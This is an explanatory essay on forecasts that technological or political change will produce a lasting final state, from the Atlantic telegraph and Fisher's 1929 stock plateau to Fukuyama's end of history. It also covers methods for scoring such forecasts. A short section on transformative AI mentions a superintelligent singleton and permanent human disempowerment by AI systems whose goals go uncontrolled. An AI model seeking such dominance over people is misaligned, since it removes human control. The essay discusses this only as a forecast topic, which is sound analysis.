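# Predictions of a final settled state after technological change, and how they have held up

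## What a prediction of a final settled state says

A prediction of a final settled state is a forecast that a major change, usually a new technology or a political upheaval, will lead to a condition that lasts without further basic change. The major change is called the transition. Forecasters have expected a last form of government, an end to war, a stationary economy and an end to human work, and some researchers now expect artificial intelligence (AI) to bring about a final state. Such a forecast can be wrong in more ways than an ordinary one, as two predictions about the Atlantic telegraph show.

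On 10 August 1843 Samuel Morse, the American telegraph pioneer, wrote to the US Treasury Secretary that a telegraph line "may with certainty be established across the Atlantic Ocean". The letter appears in *The Story of the Atlantic Telegraph* by Henry Field, whose brother Cyrus, a merchant, took on the project. A cable laid in 1858 worked for little more than a month, and the first lasting one spanned the ocean on 27 July 1866, 23 years after Morse's letter, according to *Morse's visions of submarine telegraphy* from Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology.

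Henry Field wrote that the telegraph cable tended to "bind the human race in unity, peace, and concord", and that love and tenderness would run along the wire "forever". The New Atlantis quotes the first line in an article about the high hopes of the telegraph's early days.

Morse needed one working cable to be right. Had it snapped a week later, the forecast would still have come true. Field needed a good deal more, because that forecast contains three claims:

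1. The transition occurs: somebody lays a working cable.
2. It leads to this state and no other: the cable produces concord among nations and not, say, armies that mobilise faster.
3. The state lasts: the concord does not break down later.

Each claim needs its own evidence. There was plenty of evidence that the cable could work. Morse had run experiments in New York harbour. In 1854 Matthew Maury, head of the National Observatory in Washington, reported that the sea bed between Newfoundland and Ireland was a plateau of suitable depth, and that samples from it held tiny shells but no sand, which suggested that no current disturbed the bottom. None of this was evidence that the cable would make Britons and Americans like each other better.

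The chance that the whole forecast is right equals the chance of the transition, times the chance that the transition, if it happens, leads to the predicted state, times the chance that this state, once reached, lasts. If a forecaster is 90% sure of the transition and gives even odds to each of the other two steps, the whole forecast has a 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 chance of being right, or a little over one in five. Strong evidence that a technology is coming can make the whole forecast feel close to certain when most of the doubt is about the later two steps.

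### Terms for lasting and ending

The forecaster decides what counts as basic change. A couple who retire to a cottage and call it their last move are predicting a final settled state, and they would be wrong if they moved to the coast but not if they repainted the kitchen. *What is lock-in*, an essay from the group Formation Research, makes a similar allowance by putting error bounds on stability, so the Great Wall of China counts as the same wall even though some of its bricks have moved. A final state can even contain a lot of movement, provided it stays within limits, as in an economy that swings between boom and bust for ever.

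A state is an equilibrium if no one who could change it would gain by doing so. Two supermarket queues of equal length are in equilibrium, since no shopper gets out sooner by switching. If a third till opens a minute later, that equilibrium ends. Showing that a state is an equilibrium is therefore little evidence of how long it will last, because something from outside can still upset it. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman mention a historical case in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a study of how artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any task as well and as cheaply as a person) might make institutions last. Japan almost completely suppressed the use of guns while it was fairly isolated, but its government went back to firearms after an American fleet visited in 1853.

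A state can also last for years without being an equilibrium. For example, a man may keep paying for a gym he has not visited since 2019 because he never gets round to cancelling, even though it would take five minutes and leave him better off.

Equilibrium also does not imply one particular outcome. Driving on the left works if everybody does it, and so does driving on the right. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) points out that most coordination problems have several equilibria, some much better than others, and that getting out of a bad one "may be costly or impossible". A forecaster who has shown that a technology leads to some equilibrium still has to show that it leads to the one in the forecast.

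"Absorbing state" is a much stricter term, from the mathematics of random processes, for a state that a process has zero chance of leaving once it enters. The last square of a board game is an example. Good examples on the scale of societies are scarce, and even human extinction is not a clear one. The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), thinks it more likely than not that if humans died out and most other mammals survived, another species would eventually build a civilisation. The forecaster's description of the state therefore matters, because "no humans" may be absorbing even if "no civilisation" is not.

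If a process has a fixed chance every year of falling into an absorbing state, meaning one with no way out, it will almost surely end up in one, given enough time. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman apply the same reasoning to societies, with highly stable states in place of strictly absorbing ones. This is a fair reason to expect that some features of society will settle eventually. But anyone predicting a particular final state also has to get right which features will settle, in what form, and when, and the argument doesn't help with that.

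The hazard rate is the chance per year that a state which still exists will end. If 100 washing machines are running on New Year's Day and 7 break down by the end of the year, the hazard rate is 7% a year. An absorbing state has a hazard rate of zero, but most real states have a rate above zero. That rate can rise with age, as it does for washing machines, or fall. Over centuries, even a low rate can produce a large chance of ending.

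A forecaster can be unsure about the rate itself, which makes statements about permanence easy to misread. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman call an institution very stable if an imaginary observer who has watched millions of civilisations like this one would give it a very high probability of persisting for a very long time. Someone who knows less than that observer might give a 50% chance that an institution is very stable. They mean that they can't tell whether it is close to permanent, not that it has a 50% chance of collapsing.

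Exit routes are the ways a supposedly final state could end. A tenancy can end because the tenant gives notice, the landlord sells or the house burns down. For governments, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman list foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, new technologies that favour different values, and rebellion from within. To argue that a state will last, a forecaster usually lists such routes and explains why each has closed. This argument can fail because the list may be incomplete. In 1854 Maury ruled out anchors, icebergs, drift and currents as threats to a telegraph wire on the plateau, and concluded that it would lie "as completely beyond the reach of accident" as if it were sealed in an air-tight case. Four years later the first transatlantic cable to carry messages failed within weeks, and a British commission had to investigate the possible causes.

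### Two definitions of lock-in

Lock-in is, roughly, an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes are possible. For example, an owner can build almost anything on an empty plot, but pouring the foundations of a house narrows the choice to a few floor plans, even though no house exists yet.

Writers use "lock-in" to mean very different degrees of permanence. The social sciences use it in a fairly mild sense, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) applies it to the processes by which choices become "difficult to reverse once established". At the other extreme, *Weak point in most important century lock-in*, an essay about the long-run effects of AI, uses it to mean that things like who holds power or which religions dominate stay in place "indefinitely, plausibly for billions of years". To understand a claim that something "will lock in", a reader needs to know which sense the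 writer intends.

In *The Precipice* (2020), a book on risks to humanity's future, the philosopher Toby Ord writes of humanity "getting locked into a bad set of futures", such as extinction or a dystopia from which it can't recover. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman quote his definition of lock-in, which happens when key aspects of a civilisation's future "are almost impossible to change".

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define lock-in by uncertainty instead. A feature of the long-run future locks in at a particular time if its outcome is notably uncertain before then and a much smaller set of outcomes has more than a negligible probability afterward. For example, if ten kinds of world government are equally likely today, at 10% each, and an event cuts them to two, at 50% each, that event is a lock-in, even though nobody yet knows which of the two will result.

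The definitions differ in how they treat a dictator of the whole world who could step down at any time but never will. That world is almost impossible for its subjects to change but easy for the dictator to change, so Ord's definition gives an answer only after somebody has decided whose options count. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reject it for that reason, and they note that the problem is worse if people have deliberately created beings that dislike certain changes. MacAskill makes a related complaint about definitions that depend on whether escape is possible, because the central cases include rulers who could alter society but won't. Ord's own classification of dystopias includes something similar. *What is lock-in* summarises the classification as dystopias that nobody wants but nobody can coordinate to change, those that a small group enforces on the rest, and those that people want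 because they are misguided. In a dystopia that people want, the main obstacle to change may be that they do not wish for it. Such cases are simpler under the uncertainty definition, which depends only on how likely the change is.

The uncertainty definition also covers events that leave no single state in place. MacAskill's example is whether the United States or China becomes the dominant world power after the creation of superintelligent AI that does what its makers intend. The outcome could shape the long-run future even if the winner's system of government then changed dramatically several times, which would be a lock-in without a final settled state. A final state can also arrive without a lock-in event if the outcome was certain all along, because there was no uncertainty to reduce.

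The choice of definition determines what past failures can prove. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after 12 years, which refutes the claim that the regime was almost impossible to change. The collapse is much weaker evidence against the claim that the regime's rise narrowed the range of long-run outcomes, since a narrowing can outlive the government that caused it. The uncertainty definition fits more of the cases people worry about, but it is harder to test. MacAskill considers it the best available definition, but grants that there is no precise threshold for how much uncertainty is "notable" or how large a reduction is "significant". Its inventors also concede that it does not distinguish a rash decision to freeze society from the settled opinion of a society that has thought hard and remains open to changing its mind.

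### Three claims about transformative AI

Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that a period of enormous change could let regimes entrench themselves and then last an extremely long time. Forecasts of what such a lasting state would be mostly fall into three groups.

In *What is a Singleton?*, Nick Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton, but wrote only that it "might be perpetually stable".

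In a **multipolar balance**, several powers survive and none can ever dominate the rest. MacAskill describes a version that depends on defence taking far fewer resources than attack. If that were still true once people had invented every possible major technology, each power could in principle hold its share indefinitely.

**Permanent human irrelevance** is a lasting loss of human economic and political influence, whether or not people live comfortably. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman warn of "permanent human disempowerment" if developers keep building more AI systems, and more capable ones, without learning to control their goals. A singleton and a multipolar balance exclude each other, but human irrelevance is compatible with either, because the ruling power or powers might be AI systems.

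## How to score a prediction of a final state

Nobody can yet score forecasts about the world after transformative AI, but many older forecasts of a final state have had time to fail or come true. The verdict on them often depends on choices that the scorer makes along the way, so it helps to make those choices in a fixed order:

1. Find the original wording.
2. Name the variable that the forecast is about, and the threshold that would show the state had arrived.
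3. Fix the scope, and the date or duration.
4. Note the mechanism the forecaster gave, and how confident the forecaster was.
5. Score arrival, persistence and mechanism separately.
6. Mark as unscoreable anything that the earlier steps could not fix.

Arrival is whether the predicted state came about (yes, partly or no). Persistence is whether it lasted ("ended" or "still standing"). "Still standing" is a weaker claim than "permanent", because the state could still end.

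A forecast by the Yale economist Irving Fisher is a good one to practise on. In October 1929 the New York Times quoted him as saying that stock prices "have reached what looks like a permanently high plateau" (reprinted in Time, 2014). The American stock market had peaked a few weeks before and was about to crash.

### Wording, threshold and duration

People who repeat Fisher's line often drop the words "what looks like". It makes more sense to read those words as a sign that Fisher was not certain, because if he was only describing an appearance, no fall in prices could have proved the forecast wrong. Looking up the original also weeds out predictions that nobody made, such as a famous line about the end of infectious disease that people wrongly attribute to a US Surgeon General.

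The variable is stock prices, because Fisher was talking about prices rather than investors' total returns. The usual measure is the Dow Jones Industrial Average, which tracks the share prices of 30 large American companies and leaves out dividends. Consumer prices also fell in the early 1930s, so an investor who reinvested every dividend recovered much sooner than the Dow did.

The Dow peaked at 381.17 on 3 September 1929. By 13 November it was down to 199, according to an article by Harold Bierman of Cornell University on the causes of the crash. It fell to a low of 41.22 on 8 July 1932, about 89% below the peak, and did not close above the old peak until 23 November 1954.

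The score for Fisher's forecast depends on how far prices had to fall before they were no longer "high". If the threshold is the peak, the plateau had ended before Fisher announced it. Fisher gave a number only after the crash, in *The Stock Market Crash—and After* (1930), which puts the proper level of the plateau at about 175, with the 1926 average set at 100. That is very roughly 264 on the Dow, and prices in November 1929 were well below it. Yet Fisher also wrote that "the worst panic in history had not destroyed this new price plateau", because industrial shares at their November low were still 30% above their 1926 average. By that standard, the forecast survived the crash of 1929 but failed in the slump that followed. The midpoint of the Dow's range in 1932 was about half that of 1926.

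Scope is the range of cases that a forecast covers, which for Fisher was American shares in general. A forecaster can often defend a failed prediction by narrowing its scope afterwards, for example by saying that it applied only to well-run companies.

"Permanently" sets no end date, so evidence can refute the prediction but never confirm it, even after a century of high prices. A strict scorer counts any later fall below the threshold as a failure, while a lenient one might accept a plateau that lasted a few decades. Fisher's plateau fails both tests, as the Dow took 25 years to return to its peak. Still, a scorer who stopped in April 1930 might have judged Fisher kindly, because by Bierman's figures, share prices were then about a fifth above their level at the end of 1929.

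### Mechanism and confidence

A forecaster can predict an outcome correctly for the wrong reason, or understand the causes well and still get the outcome wrong. In 1998, the British futurist Patrick Dixon correctly predicted that people who were serious about keeping their data would back it up online. He reasoned that backing up a computer would otherwise take thousands of floppy disks. But disks that held far more were already on sale, and online backup won because it was more convenient, as the software engineer Dan Luu's 2022 review of futurists' predictions points out. Luu gave Dixon credit anyway. A harsher scorer would mark the prediction wrong because of its faulty reasoning, and a single "accuracy" score doesn't show which standard the scorer used.

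Fisher's mechanism was new methods of production. Fisher wrote that a "prime reason" to expect higher earnings was that Americans were applying science and invention to industry as never before. Invention had become a profession, whereas earlier a clergyman had invented the power loom and a portrait painter the steamboat. By Fisher's figures, productivity per factory worker rose 53.5% between 1919 and 1927. The book also has chapters on mergers, better management, the cooperative policy of labour, stable money and "The Dividends of Prohibition". Fisher thought these changes would keep profits growing and so justify permanently higher share prices.

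The forecast was right about production. Bierman cites estimates by the economist J.W. Kendrick that productivity in American manufacturing, counting both labour and capital, grew by 5.3% a year from 1919 to 1929, more than twice as fast as in the next best period Kendrick studied. The forecast was wrong about share prices, though it was not foolish to infer them from production. Gerald Sirkin (1975), in *The Stock Market of 1929 Revisited*, calculated the profit growth needed to justify the share prices of 29 large industrial companies. At the market's peak, the median company's shares cost about 15 times its yearly earnings per share. If 15 was also a normal ratio for a company whose rapid growth was over, earnings had to grow by 6% a year for five years to justify the price, and the median company's earnings had grown by 8.9% a year over the previous four. If the normal ratio was 12, the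 required growth was 10% a year. Sirkin concluded that serious overpricing was limited to about a fifth of the companies. But even the reasonable prices depended on expected profits that didn't come in the Depression.

Fisher wrote in his book that share prices would hardly return to their old ratio to earnings as long as investors could still look forward to rapid growth in earnings. A lenient scorer could treat this as a conditional forecast whose condition lapsed. But then Fisher was predicting little more than that shares stay expensive while investors expect good profits. His statement of October 1929 had no such condition, and a scorer should not let a forecaster add one after the crash.

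Fisher gave no probability, but a forecaster's investments are some indication of confidence. Bierman notes that Fisher was heavily invested in stocks before and after the October falls and lost everything, including his house.

So Fisher's forecast scores "partly" for arrival, because prices were high but never settled on a plateau, and "ended" for persistence. The mechanism he gave was right about production but wrong about its effect on prices. The forecast can be scored even though "high" is vague, because by 1932 every reasonable reading gave the same answer.

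### Why old forecasts teach little

Scoring one forecast this way is slow, but there are plenty of old lists of predictions. Luke Muehlhauser tried to score enough of them for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, to learn how far to trust a new one. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) concludes that it is difficult to learn much of value from past forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead.

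Many predictions were too vague to score. One forecast from 1964 was that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991, and whether that came true depends on whether wide access means thousands of people or billions. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is much easier to score (the actual level was about 370). Even precise forecasts can be hard to check. Researchers commissioned by Muehlhauser could not find figures for 2000 to test a prediction that 400 cities would have a million people by then.

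Most forecasters also did not say how confident they were. A forecaster whose predictions come true half the time is well calibrated if they gave each one a 50% chance, but badly overconfident if they gave each one 90%.

A hit rate also means little without a baseline, which is the score a simple method would have achieved on the same questions. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose longest questions looked 25 years ahead, built one in by giving experts fixed answers to choose from, so that random guessing would get a known share right. Collections of old forecasts rarely allow this. For Fisher, extending the trend gives a crude baseline. The Dow rose by about 18% a year from 1922 to 1929, and continuing that line to 1932 would have predicted a level of nearly 480. Fisher's prediction of a plateau was more cautious but still badly wrong.

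Incentives were weak too. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with the best-known long-range studies ever went back to check their forecasts. This problem is worse for predictions of a final state, because they have no due date to prompt a check.

*The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, has several of these faults. It lists 100 technical innovations as very likely by 2000, and a panel of eight experts later judged about 45% of them accurate. Kahn and Wiener added that they would endorse roughly 90–95% of the list, which could mean they expected 90 to 95 of the innovations to happen, or only that they thought 90 to 95 had a good chance. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, prefers the first reading because of a second list in the book. Kahn and Wiener called the items on that list less likely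 and gave them odds that work out to between 17% and 83%, so they must have put the first 100 above 83%. On that reading they were very overconfident. But nobody polled other experts in 1967, so we can't tell whether 45% was a good score for such a list.

### The dispute over futurists

Holden Karnofsky took a more hopeful view in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022). Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, had argued that AI could make this the most important century for humanity, and a common objection was that nobody can see that far ahead. To test this, he had the consultancy Arb Research score predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. All three are famous for their science fiction rather than for accurate predictions, and Arb scored only their nonfiction. The counts below cover predictions about what would happen at least 30 years later.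 The last column is not Karnofsky's, and it counts every prediction in the middle group as wrong.

| Writer | Right | Ambiguous or near miss | Wrong | Share right without the middle group | Share right if the middle group is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 14 | 29 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 48 | 148 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 7 | 41 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky called Asimov's record quite impressive, because many of the correct predictions were far from obvious, and Heinlein's unserious.

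Luu scored futurists from Wikipedia's list of well-known ones and got far lower figures: 10% for Dixon, 7% for the inventor Ray Kurzweil and 3% for the physicist Michio Kaku. Others on the list made predictions too vague to score. Kurzweil's admirers claim he was 86% accurate, counting predictions that were "essentially correct" but a year or two off. Luu checked a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions that one admirer had cited and found that 4 of the 59 that could be rated were correct.

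The scoring rules explain part of the gap. Karnofsky left near misses out of the percentages, while Luu counted them as misses and left out only ambiguous cases. Luu also would not score a statement that something "may well" happen, since nothing could make it false, and found several such statements among the predictions Arb had scored as correct. Karnofsky and Luu also disagree about Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, which volunteers had rated on a five-point scale. Luu says Karnofsky took 12% of these to be true, a figure that comes from pooling all the volunteers' ratings. Luu instead averaged the ratings for each prediction, and only 3 of the 105 averages rounded to "true".

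Most of the gap probably comes from the forecasters and the kind of predictions they made. Luu grants that Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein would stay well ahead of the listed futurists even if near misses counted against them. Scorers also differ when they use the same rubric. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* (2025), Jonny Spicer had AI models score one of Asimov's newspaper articles by Arb's rules. The models gave the same score as Arb on 7 of the 10 predictions that both had picked out, and their scores were generally harsher.

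It makes sense to score a prediction of a final state leniently on its date and strictly on everything else. A prediction of permanent world government can still be right if the government forms 20 years late, but it is wrong if the government forms on time and falls apart a year later.

Arb separated predictions about what technology would be able to do from predictions about its effects on the economy or culture. Subtracting the first group from the totals in Karnofsky's tables shows that all three writers did worse on the second. Asimov was right on 73% of the predictions about technology itself and 32% of the rest, Clarke on 51% and 40%, and Heinlein on 41% and 19%. Some of these groups are small, but the pattern fits an impression reported in the essay *Futurism's Track Record*, that futurists judge technical feasibility much better than long-term social consequences. This difference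 matters more here than the overall percentages because forecasts of a final state are mostly about social consequences. Such forecasts are also right only if the result lasts, which none of these percentages measure.

### Which predictions people remember

Muehlhauser noticed that people who think long-range forecasting works tend to list a few old predictions that look prescient, while skeptics list a few that failed badly. Either side can find as many examples as it likes. Luu points out that a futurist who makes 500 predictions and gets 4% right still has 20 successes to advertise.

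Failed predictions are often more fun to quote than successful ones. Time says Fisher's plateau is one of his most frequently quoted predictions because it was so wrong. Few people quote him on factory productivity, which was the part that held up. Roger Babson, a stock forecaster of the same period, is remembered for predicting the crash of 1929, but he had also predicted crashes in 1926, 1927 and 1928.

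Predictions that came true, by contrast, soon seem too obvious to count as predictions. One of the best-rated items on Kahn and Wiener's list was "pervasive business use of computers", which now seems like a safe guess. It may have been just as safe in 1967, or it may have been a real insight, and nobody can tell which without a record of what other people expected at the time.

The best defence against selection bias is to choose the forecasters or documents before looking at how their predictions turned out, and then to score every prediction. Karnofsky and Luu both did something close to this. Karnofsky used three writers whom fans already grouped together, and Luu used a list that Wikipedia's editors had drawn up. Luu found no good forecasters on that list, had to add some from memory, and admits that this may have biased the comparison.

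Even a fair sample of predicted final states will look worse than it should, because only failures can be scored conclusively. If a state collapses after three years, the prediction can be marked wrong immediately, but a permanent state can only ever be marked "still standing".

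## The last form of government

Most people who predict a last form of government give no date, but in 1961 the Soviet Communist Party announced that communism would be largely in place by 1980. The idea that industrial society has one political destination was already more than a century old, and people have disagreed widely about what it is. Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels expected a society without classes. A group of American economists expected capitalist and communist countries to become alike. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama expected liberal democracy, in which voters choose the government and the law limits its power.

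### Communism

Marx and Engels wrote in the *Communist Manifesto* (1848) that all history so far had been a history of class struggles, and that modern industry would end those struggles. Competition would ruin small producers until society consisted mostly of a few owners and a mass of wage workers. Factories would bring the workers together, where they could organise, and worsening economic crises would give them a reason to. The workers would then take power and put production under common ownership. Marx and Engels saw the state as a means for one class to hold down another, so they thought it would lose its purpose once no owning class was left. Engels later wrote that it would wither away.

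They expected change to continue after that point, with only the absence of classes being final. Marx wrote in 1859 that capitalism would close the "prehistory" of human society, which suggests that he expected much to happen afterwards. A society reaches their final stage only when it has no classes and no coercive state, so a country run by a communist party does not qualify.

No country has reached communism. In 1847 Engels expected the revolution to come at about the same time in all the advanced countries, or at least in England, America, France and Germany. Communists instead took power by revolution in Russia and China, where most people were peasants, and the Soviet army installed them in East Germany. Soviet leaders called their country socialist, meaning that it was on the way to communism.

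The Soviet Communist Party's 1961 programme is useful for judging predictions of communism because it set dates, without which the party could have said indefinitely that communism was on its way. Under Nikita Khrushchev, the party promised to overtake the United States in production per head by 1970. By 1980 there would be abundance for everyone, with rent-free housing and free public transport, and "the present generation of Soviet people shall live in communism". The programme also set production targets for 1980. That year the country made about 148 million tonnes of steel against a target of 250 million, and generated about 1,300 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity against a target of at least 2,700 billion.

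The Soviet Union never overtook the United States either. Soviet income per head in 1989 was $7,744, compared with $18,095 in America, according to figures used by the political scientists Przeworski and Limongi in *Modernization* (1997). The party dropped its timetable in 1986, and the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991. A few communist dictatorships survive, but The New Republic's *Francis Fukuyama Was Right About Liberal Democracy* describes them as communist "more in name than practice".

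Communism therefore scores "no" for arrival and can't be scored for persistence. The Soviet regime, which was only meant to be a transition to communism, lasted 74 years. Factories did help workers to organise, as predicted, but workers in the richest countries mostly used their unions and votes to get higher wages and pensions rather than to end capitalism. A Marxist can still reply that capitalism has not finished yet. This is a possible defence of the 1848 forecast, which had no date, but not of the one for 1980.

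### Convergence

In *Industrialism and Industrial Man* (1960), the labour economists Clark Kerr, John Dunlop, Frederick Harbison and Charles Myers expected industry to make the two sides of the Cold War more alike, and neither side to win the contest of ideas. A steel mill needs literate workers, trained managers and rules about pay and discipline, whether it is in Ohio or the Urals. They argued that the group that starts industrialisation, such as a dynasty, a merchant class or a revolutionary party, shapes its early course but gradually loses influence. Educated workers are hard to run by command, so dictators would have to relax their control, while governments in market economies would regulate more. Both sides would arrive at "pluralistic industrialism", in which a strong state, large enterprises and occupational associations share power and settle conflicts by bargaining.

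Much of the predicted social convergence happened, with industrial countries coming to have similar schools, cities and office jobs. When Kerr revisited the question in 1983, he found a lot of convergence in how people worked and lived, but much less in political structures and beliefs.

If industrial society weakens dictatorships, they should fall more often as countries grow richer. Przeworski and Limongi's study of 135 countries between 1950 and 1990 is a good test of this political prediction, and it found that they did, up to a point. A dictatorship's chance of giving way to democracy in a given year was 0.7% in countries with incomes below $1,000 per head and 6.4% in those between $5,001 and $6,000 (all in 1985 dollars, adjusted for differences in price levels). Above $7,000 it was 3.3%, although that figure rests on a single transition in 30 years of observations. Only 19 of the 123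 dictatorships developed for long enough to reach a "modern" income, and those that fell did so at very different levels. East Germany's reached $10,433 before it fell, while Singapore's was still in power at $11,698.

A dictatorship that falls after decades of growth may not have fallen because of that growth. Przeworski and Limongi give the example of Taiwan, which grew quickly from the early 1960s and held a contested presidential election in the mid-1990s. If its dictatorship had a 2% chance of ending each year for reasons unrelated to development, it would have had about a 50% chance of ending by 1995 even if Taiwan had stayed poor.

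The communist governments of Eastern Europe collapsed instead of developing into a mix of their system and the West's. China adopted markets but kept one-party rule. Convergence scores "partly" for arrival because the way people live and work became similar across countries, but politics did not. The social similarities have lasted, but pluralistic industrialism never became the common political order, so its persistence can't be scored.

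### Fukuyama's argument

*Have we reached the end of history?* (Fukuyama, 1989) explicitly rejected convergence. It suggested that the century was ending with an outright victory for economic and political liberalism, and that this might be "the end point of mankind's ideological evolution". A magazine version appeared that summer, a few months before the Berlin Wall fell. Its title, "The End of History?", made Fukuyama famous, and psychologists later used the phrase to name an illusion about personal change.

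The full argument is in Fukuyama (1992), *The End of History and the Last Man*. It begins with natural science, because almost everyone agrees that scientific knowledge accumulates. Science pushes all countries in the same direction for two reasons. It brings military advantages, so a state that values its independence has to modernise. It also opens the same possibilities for production everywhere, and countries that want the resulting wealth have to build central governments, move people into cities and educate them. Fukuyama thought science favoured capitalism too. Central planning had been enough to reach the industrial level of Europe in the 1950s, but it worked badly in an economy built on information and innovation.

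So far this is close to Kerr. But Fukuyama denied that economics could explain democracy, since Germany under Bismarck and Japan after 1868 had both industrialised under authoritarian rule. He took his explanation from Hegel, the German philosopher who also gave him the idea of an end of history. It was that people want recognition, or acknowledgement of their worth by others. In Hegel's story, history starts with a fight for prestige, in which the man who fears death submits and becomes a slave. Neither man is satisfied, because the slave gets no recognition and the master gets it only from someone he looks down on. The American and French revolutions solved this problem by making recognition equal and mutual, with rights to guarantee it. As people become richer and better educated, they demand this kind of recognition, and a dictatorship that only keeps them comfortable no longer satisfies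 them.

Fukuyama then considered the rivals to liberal democracy. Hereditary monarchy and fascism had already lost, and communism was losing because it offered a defective form of recognition. If liberal democracy satisfies the desire for recognition that has driven history, and does so better than any other system, there is no reason to expect a further stage. This is the weakest step in his argument, because it covers only the rivals people had thought of by 1989.

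Fukuyama also described how his final state could end. In the last part of the 1992 book, he asked whether equal recognition satisfies people. Critics on the left say that capitalism leaves citizens too unequal for recognition to be equal. Fukuyama was more worried by Friedrich Nietzsche's objection that some people want others to recognise them as superior. In a passage that Quillette's *Last Man Standing* quotes at length, he warned that people with no just cause left to fight for might fight against peace and democracy out of boredom.

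Critics often misread Fukuyama's claim that the search for a better ideal of government had ended. He expected wars and coups to continue, so Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990, which some critics raised, was no evidence against him. He also granted that some democracies might lapse into theocracy or military rule. His claim was about a system of government, not about whether American dominance after 1991 would last.

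Fukuyama also made a claim about what would happen in practice. In 1989 he wrote that there were reasons to think the ideal would govern the material world "in the long run". In 1992 he asked whether history would eventually lead "the greater part of humanity" to liberal democracy, and answered yes. That part of the claim can be checked by counting how many people live in liberal democracies.

### Counting democracies

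The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg rates countries with the help of more than 4,200 scholars and other experts. In *Democracy Report 2026*, Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) count 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. There were 36 democracies fifty years earlier and a peak of 95 in 2016. Autocracies now contain 74% of the world's people, up from 50% in 2005. Only 7% live in liberal democracies, the kind Fukuyama had in mind, down from 17% in 2005. That share dropped sharply in 2025, when the United States lost its V-Dem classification as a liberal democracy for the first time in over 50 years.

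V-Dem may have misclassified another 21 countries that are close to the line between democracy and autocracy. There could therefore be anywhere from 74 to 95 democracies, so it is not certain that autocracies are in the majority.

Nord and colleagues also report averages on a scale from 0 to 1. How bad these look depends on what gets equal weight:

| What counts equally | Peak score | Fall since the peak | When the 2025 level was last seen |
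|---|---|---|---|
| Each country | 0.41 in 2012 | 10% | 1995 |
| Each person | 0.39 in 2003 | 30% | 1978 |
| Each dollar of economic output | 0.60 in 2000 | over 36% | Not in the past 50 years |

If one country has a billion people and nine others have ten million each, a drop of 0.3 in the big country's democracy score alone lowers the average across countries by 0.03, but the average across people by about 0.28. India has had this kind of effect on the real figures. It has roughly 18% of the world's people, and V-Dem classed it as a democracy in 2005 but now classes it as an electoral autocracy, a country that holds elections without the freedoms that would make them fair. That change accounts for most of the fall in the share of people who live in democracies.

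The average country is therefore more democratic than it was when Fukuyama wrote his article in 1989, but the average person lives under a less democratic government. On these figures, a forecast about which system most states will adopt looks fairly good. A forecast about "the greater part of humanity" looks bad, because it should be judged by counting people rather than countries.

Adam Przeworski told Selcuk Gultasli in an interview, *Professor Przeworski*, that there are more democratic countries than ever and that he does not trust V-Dem's measurements. They disagree partly because Przeworski and V-Dem define democracy differently. Przeworski requires only that voters can choose and remove their governments through elections. V-Dem also requires free media and room for opposition parties to organise, and its liberal category requires courts and a legislature that restrain the government.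 Fukuyama's ideal included basic rights and the rule of law, so V-Dem's liberal category is closer to what he predicted.

### Whether rich democracies last

Fukuyama's forecast also depends on democracy persisting once it arrives, and Przeworski and Limongi's study seemed to support this strongly. In countries with incomes below $1,000 per head, a democracy had a 12.5% chance of collapsing each year, which implies an expected life of eight years. The 32 democracies with incomes above $6,055 lasted a combined 736 years without a collapse, including 252 years of economic crisis. Przeworski and Limongi concluded that such democracies "could expect to last forever".

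They suggested that people in a rich country have less reason to try to seize everything, because extra income matters less to those who already have plenty and a rich economy takes longer to recover from a fight.

"Forever" was too strong a word for how long rich democracies would last. The $6,055 threshold was the income of Argentina in 1975, the richest democracy that had fallen, so by definition no democracy had fallen above it. The real evidence is the 736 years that democracies spent above the threshold without a collapse, and even that is consistent with some yearly risk of collapse. If rich democracies had a 0.4% chance of collapsing each year, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of seeing no collapse in 736 years. At that rate, a democracy has an 18% chance of collapsing within 50 years.

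Przeworski says Thailand is the only democracy that has since fallen at a slightly higher income. Hungary is the disputed case. Mounk (2020), in *The End of History Revisited*, converts the threshold to about $14,500 in 2019 dollars, puts Hungary far above it, and argues that Prime Minister Viktor Orbán had turned the country into an elected dictatorship. Kaufman (2025), in *Democratic Resilience in the United States*, puts the threshold at $35,966. Hungary falls below that figure only because he treats the original amount as 1975 dollars. The original is in 1985 dollars, so the threshold is roughly $18,000 in 2025 dollars, and Hungary was well above it.

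So Hungary is an exception to the rule if it stopped being a democracy. V-Dem classed it as an electoral autocracy at the end of 2025. But Orbán then lost the 2026 election, and a country whose voters can remove the government is a democracy by Przeworski's definition. That definition is hard to apply in advance, because until a government like Orbán's loses, nobody can be sure whether it wins because it is popular or because it is impossible to beat.

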